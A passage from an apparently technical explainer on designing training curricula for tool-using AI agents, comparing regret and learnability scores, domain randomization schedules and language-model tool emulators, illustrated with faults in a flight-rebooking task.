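| F1: timeout | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| F2: search outage | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| F3: stale price | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| F4: payment outage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| F5: duplicated field | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

With the average prediction, PVL ranks the faults by how often the agent succeeds, so the nearly harmless F5 comes first. MaxMC gives the same score to all four faults that the agent has ever solved. A real value network would do better because its prediction can change after the fault appears, but a late fault leaves few steps for that.

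### What the scores select in practice

Rutherford and colleagues tested both scores in their navigation simulator, where a robot must reach a goal using distance readings from a laser sensor. They took the best agent from a replay run that used MaxMC, ran it on random levels, and collected 2,500 of those levels, spread evenly over ten bins by success rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the agent on each level again and compared the level's scores with the agent's success rate.

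MaxMC had no correlation with learnability, defined as p(1 − p) where p is the success rate, and a slight positive correlation with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered often scored as high as the useful ones. In the abstract, Rutherford and colleagues make the stronger claim that these scores correlate with success rate instead of regret. On solvable levels, regret falls as the success rate rises, so even a slight positive correlation with success rate is the opposite of what a regret estimate should show. But the test covers one agent in one simulator, and they offer poor value prediction under partial observation only as a hypothesis for the cause.

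The contents of the replay buffers are stronger evidence. Averaged over training, the levels stored by prioritized replay and ACCEL had a mean learnability of 0.01 or 0.02, out of a maximum of 0.25. The agents already succeeded in 84% to 97% of their attempts at these levels. The 97% was for ACCEL with MaxMC, so editing levels didn't help when easy levels scored highly.

Selecting levels by true regret worked much better. Rutherford and colleagues sampled only solvable levels and scored them by failure rate, which matched the performance of their own learnability-based method in single-robot navigation. When they used the same score to choose from all levels, performance was poor because unsolvable levels scored highest.

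### Why p(1 − p)?

Learnability, p(1 − p), can be read as an expected improvement. The agent has probability p of producing a successful attempt to learn from, and its success rate can rise by at most 1 − p. The product is largest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. Rutherford and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Tzannetos and colleagues proved, for two simple learning settings, that choosing the task with the highest p(1 − p) gives the greatest expected improvement at each step.

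The same expression is the variance of a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its connection to training follows from the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's weights raises the success rate fastest. Let u be the gradient of the log-probability of the actions in one rollout, and R its reward. With the mean reward as the baseline, the policy gradient is the average of (R − p) · u. Successes occur with probability p and have the weight 1 − p. Failures occur with probability 1 − p and have the weight −p. Adding the two gives

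∇p = p(1 − p) · (u₊ − u₋)

where u₊ is the average of u over successes and u₋ the average over failures. The gradient is therefore learnability multiplied by the average difference between what the agent does when it succeeds and when it fails. That difference varies from fault to fault, so learnability is only part of a fault's training value.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a large group, so only the square root of learnability remains. The faults stay in the same order, but the relative gaps between them shrink. F1's factor is 36% of F2's without the division and 60% with it.

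For the flight example, the two measures disagree about which fault to train on:

| Fault | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| F1: timeout | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| F2: search outage | 0.45 | 0.2475 |
| F3: stale price | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| F4: payment outage | 0 | 0 |
| F5: duplicated field | 0.01 | 0.0291 |

F3 ranks first by regret because the agent has slightly more to gain there in total. F2 ranks first by learnability because the agent's own attempts there currently contain more information about how to succeed, while four in five attempts under F3 fail and give little indication of what would have worked. The two measures differ mostly in which fault to replay first. Once the agent succeeds under F2 95% of the time, F2's learnability falls to 0.0475, and F3 then has the higher learnability.

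Regret and learnability disagree for longer if the reference solver's 70% is the best that any agent can do under F3. An agent that reaches 70% has no regret left, but F3's learnability is then 0.21, higher than at the start. Learnability does not account for the ceiling, so the trainer would keep selecting F3 after the agent had nothing left to learn from it. Rutherford and colleagues restrict their method to deterministic environments with two outcomes, which excludes faults that clear at random.

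In their experiments with other formulas, excluding levels with success rates of 0 or 1 explained only part of the benefit. One alternative gave all the other levels the same score. It did worse than p(1 − p) but beat the replay methods in robot navigation and in XLand-Minigrid, the varied grid tasks that Monette and colleagues also used. A formula close to true regret, which would favour F3, matched p(1 − p) in navigation and did worse on the grid tasks.

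### Sampling for Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues built a simple algorithm around this score. With faults in place of levels and their default settings, it works as follows:

1. Draw 5,000 random faults.
2. Run the current agent under each fault, without updating it, and record the success rate p.
3. Calculate p(1 − p) for each fault and keep the top 1,000.
4. Train for 50 updates. In each batch, draw half of the faults uniformly from the stored 1,000 and generate the other half at random.
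5. Discard the stored faults and return to step 1.

The algorithm needs no staleness term because it rebuilds the whole list regularly. Its scoring doesn't use a value network, although the agents in the experiments trained with one. When Rutherford and colleagues kept the standard replay methods but replaced MaxMC with learnability, performance improved, which supports their view that the score was the main problem. In their experiments, training only on selected levels worked better in navigation, while a half-and-half mix was slightly better in mazes.

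Screening took little time in these simulators. In the maze experiments it took 2.2 seconds of a 38-second training cycle, because a single graphics processor can run thousands of mazes at once. For tool-using agents, screening 5,000 faults with eight rollouts each would take 40,000 rollouts, and the trainer would have to repeat this every 50 updates. Training itself would need only 12,800 rollouts over the same period if each update used 32 faults with eight rollouts each. A language-model version would have to screen far fewer faults or get its success rates from the training rollouts.

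### Newer scores

*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) keeps PVL but adds two terms. The first is the average error of a model that learns to predict the next observation, multiplied by a weight α. It is added to PVL on the reasoning that an agent also loses return when it misjudges how the environment will respond. The second term, co-learnability, estimates whether training on one task helps with others. It is the average fall in the difficulty scores of replayed tasks after the agent trains on that one task. If practising F2 helped with other outages, for example, the trainer would choose F2 more often.

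On 12 unseen mazes, TRACED's mean solve rate was 1.22 times ACCEL's after the same number of updates, though TRACED used 6% more computing time. In a separate comparison, the full method solved 70% of attempts, compared with 60% without the prediction error and 50% without co-learnability. These averages come from five training runs and have standard errors of up to 10 percentage points, so the contribution of each part is uncertain.

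Raising the weight α from 1 to 100 cut the solve rate to 7%. Tool responses might make the score especially sensitive to α, because they contain timestamps and log numbers that models can't predict and agents don't need to. A fault that added more of these could earn a high score without teaching the agent anything. Co-learnability also has a weakness, because it gives every task in a round the same credit for the overall improvement, regardless of which task caused it.

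Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, replace PVL altogether. They argue that a hard level should make the agent do worse than predicted, while PVL rewards levels where it does better. Their score, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), measures how far an attempt falls from its most promising point. Let Eₜ(j) be the discounted reward collected in the j steps after step t, plus the discounted value prediction at the end of those steps. Looking n steps ahead, the regret estimate is

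Gₜ(n) = max over j from 0 to n of Eₜ(j) − Eₜ(n)

The full score averages this over different values of n and over all steps. It is zero if the agent has never solved the level. This excludes F4, but also any solvable fault that is still too hard.

Suppose the agent's predicted chance of rebooking the flight starts at 0.5, rises to 0.8 when it finds a seat, and drops to 0.1 when the booking fails because of the stale price. The regret estimate up to that point is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The drop shows that the agent reached a good position and then lost it, which a success rate cannot show. But the derivation assumes a deterministic environment, so the estimate also counts drops caused by bad luck as regret.

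Mead and colleagues also built a learned level generator, DEGen, which creates each part of a maze only when the agent is about to see it. DEGen receives a reward after each part, based on the agent's regret estimates over the steps that follow, whereas a generator that designs the whole maze in advance receives one reward at the end. The more frequent rewards make it easier to tell which choices made the level difficult. The table gives average solve rates on unseen levels over eight training runs. In the second maze task, the agent must find a key and unlock a door. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes into place.

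| Method and score | Mazes | Mazes with key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritized replay, PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| Prioritized replay, MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| Prioritized replay, MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL, PVL | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL, MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| Sampling for Learnability | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| DEGen, MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

MNA has a large advantage in the mazes with a key, where few random levels require the key. It loses that advantage in Sokoban, where ACCEL does much better with MaxMC. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, and Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC works better when many of the remaining levels are already difficult. Sampling for Learnability's collapse to 2% suggests that it could also do badly on fault catalogues that contain mostly unsolvable combinations.

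DEGen's advantage grew with the size of the environment. It solved 80% of the largest mazes with a key, compared with 43% for replay with MNA. However, it took about four times as long to train as the replay methods. Like PAIRED, it requires training a second network, although this network gets more frequent feedback than PAIRED's.

### Which scores work with GRPO?

Most of these scores are unavailable in ordinary GRPO training because they depend on a value network.

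| Score | What the trainer needs |
|---|---|
| Original replay score, PVL | Value network |
| MaxMC | Value network and the best return so far |
| TRACED | Value network and a model that predicts observations |
| MNA | Value network and a record of whether the agent has ever succeeded |
| Learnability | Success rate over several rollouts |

A trainer could substitute the group's mean reward for the missing predictions, but this adds no information. With a final reward of 0 or 1 and no discounting, PVL then equals p(1 − p), where p is the group's success rate, and the original replay score equals twice that. MaxMC becomes the failure rate for any fault that the agent has solved at least once. MNA loses its main benefit, because a constant prediction can't show where in the task the agent's chance of success fell.

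Learnability therefore fits GRPO best, since every training group already provides a success rate. A trainer could store that rate with the fault and use it in the replay formula, along with the staleness term. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) does something similar for an agent that learns a survival game. It uses prioritized replay with learnability as the score, calculated from the agent's most recent training episodes, so replaying a level also updates its score without a separate evaluation.

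## How can fault severity rise as the agent improves?

Replay methods score each fault separately, but many faults can be varied from mild to severe, for example by changing how often calls time out. A trainer can start the severity near zero and raise it whenever the agent copes with the current level, which Li and colleagues call difficulty-driven evolution. This requires only a severity scale and a rule for moving along it, without an adversary or a value network.

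### Automatic domain randomization

The best-known rule, automatic domain randomization, comes from robotics. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation, first to turn a block and then to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. The simulator had many adjustable properties, including friction, gravity and the delay before a movement. In earlier work, the researchers had set a range for each property manually. Automatic domain randomization adjusts these ranges during training.

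Each property λᵢ has its own range, from which the trainer draws uniformly:

λᵢ ~ U(Lᵢ, Hᵢ)

At the start, Lᵢ and Hᵢ both equal a value calibrated to the real robot, so nothing varies. The algorithm then alternates at random between ordinary training episodes and tests. A test works as follows:

1. Pick one property at random and set it to one end of its range. Draw all the other properties from their ranges as usual.
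2. Run the agent and count the goals it reaches.
3. Store the count in a buffer that belongs to that end of that range.
4. When the buffer holds m results, average them and empty it.
5. If the average reaches an upper threshold, move that end outward by a fixed step. If it is at or below a lower threshold, move the end inward. Otherwise leave it alone.

In OpenAI's example, training begins with one cube size and gradually covers a wider range. The agent also trains on the test episodes, so testing wastes little data.

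The researchers hoped that wide ranges would teach the hand to adapt as well as to tolerate variation. They expected a network with memory to learn to adjust to whichever environment it was in once there were too many to memorize a solution for each. The equivalent for a tool-using agent would be to notice after two timeouts that a service is unreliable and start checking the results it returns.

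On the real hand, policies trained with automatic ranges did better than those trained with hand-set ranges, after about 14 days of training each. On the block task, the policy with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 goals in a row, compared with 2.7 for the one with hand-set ranges, over ten trials each. On the Rubik's Cube, the averages were 3.8 and 1.8 successful moves out of the 43 needed for a full scramble, and neither policy got halfway. The best cube policy averaged 26.8 moves and completed the scramble in 20% of trials, but it had trained for months at a larger scale, while the researchers kept changing the model and the simulator.

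The comparison was somewhat unfair to the hand-set ranges, because the researchers had not retuned them after changing the hardware and the simulator. An older policy trained with hand-set ranges had averaged 18.8 goals on the block task, but it averaged only 4.0 on the new set-up. The experiment therefore shows that automatic ranges can replace a lot of manual tuning, but not that they would have beaten well-tuned fixed ranges.

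The block comparison also leaves open whether the benefit came from widening the ranges gradually or from ending up with wider ranges. The automatic ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide as the hand-set ones by the paper's measure, the average natural logarithm of Hᵢ − Lᵢ. In a separate experiment, the researchers fixed the ranges that the automatic method had reached at four stages and trained new policies from scratch on each. The policy trained on gradually widening ranges learned much faster than all four, and the wider the fixed ranges, the slower the learning. This experiment is better evidence for raising severity step by step, though the researchers ran it only in simulation.

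### Learning where to sample

Active domain randomization, a different method with a similar name, keeps the ranges fixed and learns where to sample within them. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) argues that uniform sampling can produce poor and inconsistent policies because some variations are more informative than others. *Generating Automatic Curricula via Self-Supervised Active Domain Randomization* (Raparthy, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) describes how a second network, the discriminator, judges whether a trajectory came from a standard reference environment or a randomized one. A learned sampler proposes environments and earns more reward the more confidently the discriminator classifies them as randomized. An additional term pushes the sampler's proposals apart.

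This reward would need to change for tool faults. A 503 error in the trajectory reveals the fault to the discriminator even if the agent handles it perfectly. The sampler could therefore earn a high reward for faults that the agent has already mastered, or for the payment outage F4, which it can never solve. Showing the discriminator only the agent's later actions might help, but a sensible detour to a partner search also looks different from an undisturbed run.

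### Widening a timeout range

A timeout probability suits automatic domain randomization well because it has a natural zero and raising it almost always makes the task harder. Only the upper end of its range needs to move, since the lower end can stay at 0.

Suppose the trainer starts with a range of 0–2% per tool call on the 12-call rebooking task. The upper end moves out by 2 percentage points if the agent succeeds in at least 80% of 40 test rollouts, and moves back if it succeeds in 60% or fewer. Early in training, the agent completes the task 95% of the time without timeouts and recovers from half of the timeouts it meets. If an unrecovered timeout ruins the attempt, and retries aren't counted as extra calls, its success rate at timeout probability u is

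0.95 × (1 − u × (1 − h))¹²

where h is the share of timeouts from which it recovers. The table follows the range as h improves, assuming that each test returns exactly the expected success rate.

| Upper end tested | Timeouts recovered | Expected success | New range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 84% | 0–4% |
| 4% | 50% | 75% | 0–4% |
| 4% | 80% | 86% | 0–6% |
| 6% | 80% | 82% | 0–8% |
| 8% | 80% | 78% | 0–8% |
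| 8% | 90% | 86% | 0–10% |

The agent passes the first test while still failing half of its recoveries, because at a 2% timeout probability only about 22% of the test rollouts contain any timeout. The success rate at low frequency therefore mostly measures how well the agent does without timeouts. Timeouts are even rarer in ordinary training rollouts, since the trainer draws the probability from the whole range. About 11% of these rollouts include a timeout when the range is 0–2%, compared with 43% when it is 0–10%. A designer who wants the agent to practise recovery early could force one timeout into each faulty rollout and vary something else, such as how many retries are needed to clear the timeout.

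### Faults with no common scale

Other faults are harder to rank by severity. Age is a poor measure of how severe stale data is, because a two-hour-old baggage allowance is usually still correct, while a two-minute-old fare may already be wrong. The severity depends on whether the value has changed and whether the agent's decision relies on it.

When tools return contradictory data, a larger disagreement can be easier to handle. If one tool gives a fare of $400 and another gives $4,000, the agent has good reason to check, but if they give $400 and $410, it may book without noticing. Automatic domain randomization would work badly here, because passing a test at the largest disagreement doesn't mean the agent can handle smaller ones.

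A tool is either available or missing, so this fault has no degrees. Its difficulty depends on whether a substitute remains, which is the case under F2 but not under F4. Five minutes of staleness, one contradictory field and one missing tool are therefore not equivalent steps in severity, and a single score from 1 to 10 would hide that.

Designers use several substitutes:

- **Frequency.** The trainer disturbs more tool calls, whatever the disturbance is. Chen and colleagues do this for tool faults.
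- **Share of rollouts.** More of the attempts at a task include a fault, and the faults themselves can stay the same.
- **Measured difficulty.** The trainer runs the agent and uses its success rate. Meituan orders training tasks this way, using pass rates from before training, along with the skills that each task requires.
- **A hand-made order.** The designer decides which situations come first, as in the Environment Tuning method described below.

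Measured difficulty is the only one of these that compares different fault types directly. But it ranks F4 as the most severe fault, so a schedule that keeps raising severity will eventually reach it unless the trainer has already excluded unsolvable faults.

### Comparing clean and faulty rollouts

NoisyAgent, the training method of Chen and colleagues, decides when to raise severity by measuring how much the faults cost the agent. The trainer runs each task many times, with disturbances in some rollouts and none in the others. It calculates advantages separately for the two sets, as described earlier, and also uses them to measure the success gap:

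Δ = success rate without disturbances − success rate with disturbances

Training starts with no disturbances. When Δ for some type of disturbance falls below 0.05, the scheduler increases both the difficulty of that type and the share of rollouts that contain it. Higher difficulty means more frequent disturbances for tools and more severe anomalies for simulated users. The total share of rollouts with disturbances rises in fixed steps and stops at 50%. In an ablation, keeping some rollouts free of disturbances mattered more than the schedule.

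The gap works better than a plain success threshold when the task itself is hard. An agent that completes a task 40% of the time without faults will probably never reach 80% with them, so a rule like the one in the timeout example would never widen the range. If the same agent succeeds 37% of the time with faults, the gap is only 3 points, so the scheduler widens the range.

However, the gap is also small when the agent fails at almost everything. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues used completed 1.75% of the tasks on a travel benchmark without disturbances and 0.75% with them. The gap was one percentage point, well below the threshold, even though disturbances cut the success rate by more than half. Pooling such tasks with easier ones would reduce this problem. A trainer could also require a minimum success rate on clean rollouts, or use the ratio of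 the two rates, as Rabanser and colleagues do in their fault robustness measure. The ratio here would be 0.43, a clear sign that the agent isn't ready for harder faults.

A threshold of 0.05 also needs many rollouts. Chen and colleagues give the batch as 32 tasks with 64 rollouts each in one place and as 16 tasks with 32 rollouts each in another. If half the rollouts are faulty and success rates are near 50%, the measured gap has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points for one larger batch and 4.4 for one smaller batch. With the smaller batch, an agent could easily pass by luck, especially if the trainer measures each type of disturbance separately. They describe no rule for reducing the severity again, but they discard groups whose rollouts all get the same reward, so excessive severity would waste rollouts but not distort the updates.

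Meituan used the same kind of gap to train LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601. Its report says that the noise became more difficult and more diverse as the model proved robust at the current level, but gives no threshold or step size. It compares training with and without noise:

| Benchmark | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, customer service | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| The same, with noise | 62.2 | 67.1 |
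| VitaBench, delivery and travel | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| The same, with noise | 13.3 | 20.5 |

Training with noise clearly improved performance under noise and did not reduce it without noise. We can't tell from these numbers whether the gradual increase was responsible, because there was no version with noise at a fixed level. The model trained with noise still lost 21 points on τ²-Bench when noise was present. A scheduler that measured the gap only on its own training disturbances wouldn't detect a loss like that. The two projects also don't independently confirm each other, because several of Chen's coauthors work at Meituan.

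### Starting with more helpful errors

Severity can also depend on how much information the agent gets about what went wrong. *Don't Just Fine-tune the Agent, Tune the Environment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a method called Environment Tuning. In one of its travel tasks, an agent that tries to book a flight with the wrong airport code normally gets the message "No available route". In the modified environment, it gets a message that the airport code is invalid, which suggests looking up the right one first.

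Their curriculum has four stages:

1. The agent learns to write valid tool calls, with rewards only for correct format and arguments.
2. It practises basic tasks with the helpful error messages.
3. The trainer adds tasks with missing information, missing tools or very long contexts, and keeps the helpful messages.
4. The ordinary error messages return.

The agent moves to the next stage when its validation accuracy has stopped improving and the size of its gradients is stable. Unlike a fixed success threshold, this rule can't leave the agent stuck forever on tasks that are too hard, but it can promote an agent that has stopped improving at a low success rate.

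This approach gives a missing tool a range of severity levels, which it otherwise lacks. For the search outage F2, the error message early in training could be "Search is down, but partner search accepts the same query". A later message could be just "Search is down", and the last could be a bare 503. The same actions complete the task throughout, but the agent has to work out more of the solution itself. The designer must eventually remove the hints, or the agent may learn to depend on them.

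With 400 training tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model started at 7.0% accuracy on the test set and reached 15.5%, 25.8%, 32.0% and 36.9% after each of the four stages. Ordinary GRPO on the whole training set from the start reached 17.4%. The agent kept improving in the last stage without the helpful messages, though that increase may reflect more training. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues found that the helpful messages improved performance by more than 20% on tasks with missing information or missing tools.

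The curriculum also relied on partial credit. From the second stage on, the reward was the share of conversation turns that the agent handled correctly. When Lu and colleagues replaced this with a single pass-or-fail reward, success on tasks with missing information or missing tools stayed close to zero. A gentler schedule alone may not be enough for agents that receive only a final reward of 0 or 1.

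The four methods differ mainly in what they increase and when:

| Method | What increases | When it increases |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic domain randomization | The range of each setting | Average performance at one end of the range reaches a threshold |
| NoisyAgent | Frequency and severity of disturbances, and share of faulty rollouts | The success gap falls below 0.05 |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | Difficulty and diversity of disturbances | The gap is small enough (no published threshold) |
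| Environment Tuning | Task complexity, then less helpful errors | Validation accuracy levels off and gradients are stable |

Of these, only automatic domain randomization has a stated rule for making training easier again.

### What a widening range can miss

All these rules respond to averages, so they track how competent the agent is overall. An agent can pass while failing completely under a particular combination of faults.

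Suppose the rebooking task has two adjustable faults, the length of the search outage and the age of the prices. The agent always fails when both settings are in the top tenth of their ranges and succeeds 90% of the time otherwise. When both are high, it might switch to the partner search correctly but then rely on an old price because it has no other price to compare it with. In a test at the longest outage, the trainer still draws the price age at random, so only 10% of the rollouts have a price age in the top tenth. The success rate is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, which is above the 80% threshold, so the outage range widens. The test at the oldest price gives the same result.

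In ordinary training, only 1% of rollouts land in the corner where outages and stale prices occur together. They lower the overall success rate by 0.9 percentage points, too little to trigger a gap threshold of 0.05. Measuring the gap separately for outages and stale prices wouldn't help much, because the agent handles each well on its own. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real disturbances can occur in combination, and they leave richer patterns to future work.

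If the agent also fails at every setting beyond the corner, the ranges will eventually stop growing, because more and more of each test falls in the region where it fails. The trainer then can't tell from the two stalled ranges that the combination is the cause. Training still doesn't concentrate on that combination, because the draws remain uniform.

Testing both settings together at their upper ends would reveal the problem immediately. But ten adjustable faults make 45 such pairs, and at 40 rollouts per pair, one round of tests would take 1,800 rollouts. An option that takes fewer rollouts is to let the schedule set only the outer limits and choose faults within them by learnability, provided that the trainer stores each result under the full combination of settings. Even then, the combination of both upper ends has zero learnability while the agent always fails on it, so the trainer would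 have to ease one of the two settings until the agent sometimes succeeds.

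## How can a language model generate the faults?

A severity schedule can only vary faults that someone has already defined and given a scale. A language model can also write new faults, including some that are hard to produce with fixed rules, such as an outdated but plausible fare. It can do any of three jobs, and the flight example shows how they differ.

A language model can rewrite the output of a real tool before the agent reads it. For example, the search tool runs normally and finds a seat for $420, and the model changes the price to $380, the fare from 20 minutes earlier, which produces F3, the stale price.

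A language model can emulate the whole tool, with no real search service involved. The model reads the agent's call and writes a plausible list of flights. To create F2, the search outage, it returns a 503 error for calls to the main search but keeps writing normal results for the partner search.

A language model can also design the next training environment based on a batch of the agent's failed attempts. For example, if it identifies that the agent often pays without rechecking the fare, it can specify more outdated fares for the next round. A program or another model then generates them.

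A designer's mistakes are usually the least harmful, because the agent never reads what the designer writes and a bad choice mostly wastes rollouts. A bad rewrite can spoil one response, while an emulator that loses track of the bookings can make a whole attempt meaningless.

### Emulating the tools

Ruan and colleagues introduced this kind of emulation in 2023 with ToolEmu, a system for finding risky behaviour in agents. GPT-4 read a tool's description and the agent's call, then wrote the result the tool would return, so testers didn't need working tools. An adversarial version of the emulator set up situations in which a careless agent was likely to do damage, and another language model judged the finished trajectories.

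ToolEmu covered 311 tools in 36 toolkits, with 144 test cases, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). An evaluation took about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours in a real sandbox. Human reviewers confirmed that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu flagged were real-world risks. The paper calls the other 31.2% a false positive rate, but that term normally means the share of safe behaviour that a test wrongly flags. The 31.2% figure measures neither that share nor how many real failures ToolEmu missed.

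A person can discard a false alarm in a safety test, but in training it counts as a failed rollout and pushes the policy away from behaviour that was fine.

Later systems nevertheless moved emulation from testing into training. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes several. ZeroSearch replaced a search engine with a language model, Simia-RL simulated tool responses for existing tasks, and GTM trained a model specifically to imitate tools. In the paper's own system, TRUSTEE, an open model with 8 billion parameters writes the tasks, simulates the user, answers the tool calls and grades the result. The tools need only names and text descriptions.

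For each call, TRUSTEE's emulator receives the interaction so far, the list of tools and the user's true goal, which the agent may not know yet. It is instructed to check first that the tool exists and that all required arguments are present and correctly formatted. If the call is invalid, it writes an error message; otherwise, it writes a realistic result consistent with the earlier ones. The errors are therefore meant to come from the agent's own mistakes, not from outages or stale data. A trainer could add F2 with one more instruction, but the emulator would have to keep the main search down and the partner search working for the rest of the task.

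A language model may not be able to generate the faults. The experiments mostly used stateless tools, which return information without changing anything. Tang and colleagues say it remains unknown whether language models can adequately simulate stateful tools, such as one for booking flights.

### How GenEnv trains its generator

An emulator with fixed instructions doesn't adapt to the agent by itself. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, train the generating model along with the agent. Both start from the same 7-billion-parameter model. They call the generator an environment simulator, but it writes tasks, not tool responses. One epoch of training works as follows:

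1. The simulator writes a batch of n tasks, often variations on one original. Each task has a goal, tool descriptions and a way to check the answer.
2. The agent attempts the tasks. A tool call earns 1 if it exactly matches the target call and 0 otherwise, while free-form answers can earn partial credit.
3. The trainer divides the number of successes, k, by n to get the empirical success rate p̂.
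4. The simulator's reward is highest when p̂ equals the target α, which is 0.5:

R(p̂) = exp(−β(p̂ − α)²)

5. The trainer drops every batch whose p̂ is more than 0.1 away from 0.5 from the simulator's training data.
6. It fine-tunes the simulator on the remaining tasks, with weights proportional to exp(λR), where λ = 1. A penalty keeps the simulator from drifting too far from its original version.
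7. The agent trains on its attempts with GRPO, and valid attempts join a growing pool of training data.

In step 6 the simulator learns to imitate its own better proposals. The weights alone would favor those proposals only weakly, because R lies between 0 and 1, so no batch can count more than e (about 2.7) times as much as another. The table applies the formula to the flight faults, assuming the simulator proposed each one equally often. Guo and colleagues give no value for β, so the table uses 10.

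| Fault | Agent's success rate | Reward | Share of weight without the filter | Passes the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: timeout | 0.90 | 0.20 | 16% | No |
| F2: search outage | 0.45 | 0.98 | 35% | Yes |
| F3: stale price | 0.20 | 0.41 | 20% | No |
| F4: payment outage | 0 | 0.08 | 14% | No |
| F5: duplicated field | 0.97 | 0.11 | 15% | No |

Without the filter, the impossible F4 would keep 14% of the weight, not much less than the 20% it would have with equal weights. The filter removes F4, but it also removes F3, which has the highest regret of the five. The simulator would start learning to propose F3 only after the agent's success rate on it had risen to about 40%.

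The filter also leaves the simulator little to learn from early on. In the experiments, the agent initially succeeded at 13.8% of the generated tasks. If every task had that success rate, only about 4% of ten-task batches would pass the filter.

The success rate later stayed mostly between 40% and 60%, which Guo and colleagues take as evidence that the simulator had learned to match the agent's ability. But some of the rise from 13.8% must have come from the agent improving. They also report that the agent's responses grew from 137 to 204 tokens by the sixth epoch, which suggests harder tasks, although reinforcement learning can lengthen responses for other reasons. GenEnv did better than a version whose simulator received no training, so the rewards probably improved the tasks.

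### What GenEnv would need to generate faults

To generate faults, GenEnv's simulator would have to write a fault specification, which a program would apply to an existing task. The existing check of the final booking would still work, and the simulator could no longer change the success rate by writing a wrong answer key. That check should also replace the exact-match reward, which suits recovery badly because different actions can lead to a valid booking. Under F2, for example, the agent might retry once before switching to the partner search, or ask the traveller about other dates first.

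The trainer would also have to measure success separately for each fault. Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of F4 and F5 tasks, and the agent fails every F4 task but succeeds at 97% of the F5 tasks. The batch then has a success rate of 48.5% and earns almost the maximum reward, even though one fault is impossible and the other is nearly trivial.

Measuring each fault separately makes the filter too narrow for small groups of rollouts. With eight rollouts per fault, a limit of 0.1 accepts a fault only if exactly four succeed, which happens 26% of the time for F2. A limit of 0.125 would accept three to five successes, and F2 would pass 69% of the time.

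Rollouts in which the planned fault never occurred shouldn't count, and the trainer needs clean rollouts for comparison.

Even with these changes, the reward, like learnability, would favor faults where the agent can only guess. The simulator would learn to propose more faults like the two indistinguishable payment timeouts.

### Reading the agent's failures

GenEnv's simulator learns from success rates, which don't show why the agent failed. Some systems from 2026 use more detailed evidence. *SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) labels each turn of an attempt, and *SENTINEL* has a language model read whole trajectories. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent being trained reads counts of its own failures and redesigns its environment. The table compares these three systems with TRUSTEE, which observes much less, and none of the four injects tool faults.

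| System | What it observes | What it changes | What checks success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | A label for each turn | Hints to the agent, and how much each trajectory counts | The benchmark's own program |
| SENTINEL | Failed and successful trajectories | The training tasks | The final database and what the agent told the user |
| TRUSTEE | The average reward of the last batch | One difficulty level for tasks, users, instructions and grading | The same 8B model that runs the simulation |
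| From Trainee to Trainer | Failure counts by type and map size | The settings of a map generator | Eight programmed checks |

SEAL assigns its labels by fixed rules, without a judging model. For example, the rules distinguish turns in which the agent failed to make a necessary call, made an unnecessary one, or left the database in the wrong state. One task resembles the airport-code example from Environment Tuning. Before training, the agent guessed the codes, received the same unhelpful error message, and gave up.

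Hu and colleagues use the labels to choose which hints the trainer adds to the agent's observations in the next round, such as advice to resolve a missing prerequisite before retrying. They also use the labels to multiply each trajectory's GRPO advantage by between 0.5 and 2, so failures with a clear remedy tend to count for more. After training, and without hints, the agent made the same wrong guess but then looked up the codes and found the fare. In one training run each with a 7-billion-parameter model, SEAL scored 40.25% on a tool-use benchmark and ordinary reinforcement learning scored 30.75%.

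SEAL's hints make the environment easier, whereas faults make it harder. The same labels could still guide a fault generator, for instance by giving more errors it can clear to an agent that tends to give up after one. But one of SEAL's rules compares the results of the agent's calls with those of a reference solution. An injected fault changes the results even when the agent does everything right, so the reference solution would probably have to run under the same fault. The labels also need a better check, because the annotator that agreed with 57 of 60 labels in an audit was an AI assistant.

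Every 12 batches of rollouts, SENTINEL's Controller samples recent failures and successes and looks for recurring patterns, such as choosing the wrong variant of a product or skipping a required confirmation. The successes show which skills need no more practice. The Proposer then writes up to ten new tasks that target these patterns, and the agent in training, called the Solver, practises them along with the original tasks.

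The Proposer starts from a sequence of tool calls that has already worked in the real environment and writes a customer request that should lead to those calls. If the agent has been confusing product variants, for example, the request might be about one of several similar products. The language model can write a request that doesn't quite match the calls, but the task can't require a database state that the tools could never produce.

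A fault generator could use the same trick. It could take a recorded run in which the reference solver ran into a search outage and rebooked the flight through the partner search, then give the agent the same task with the same outage. The recorded run would prove that the task can be completed despite the outage.

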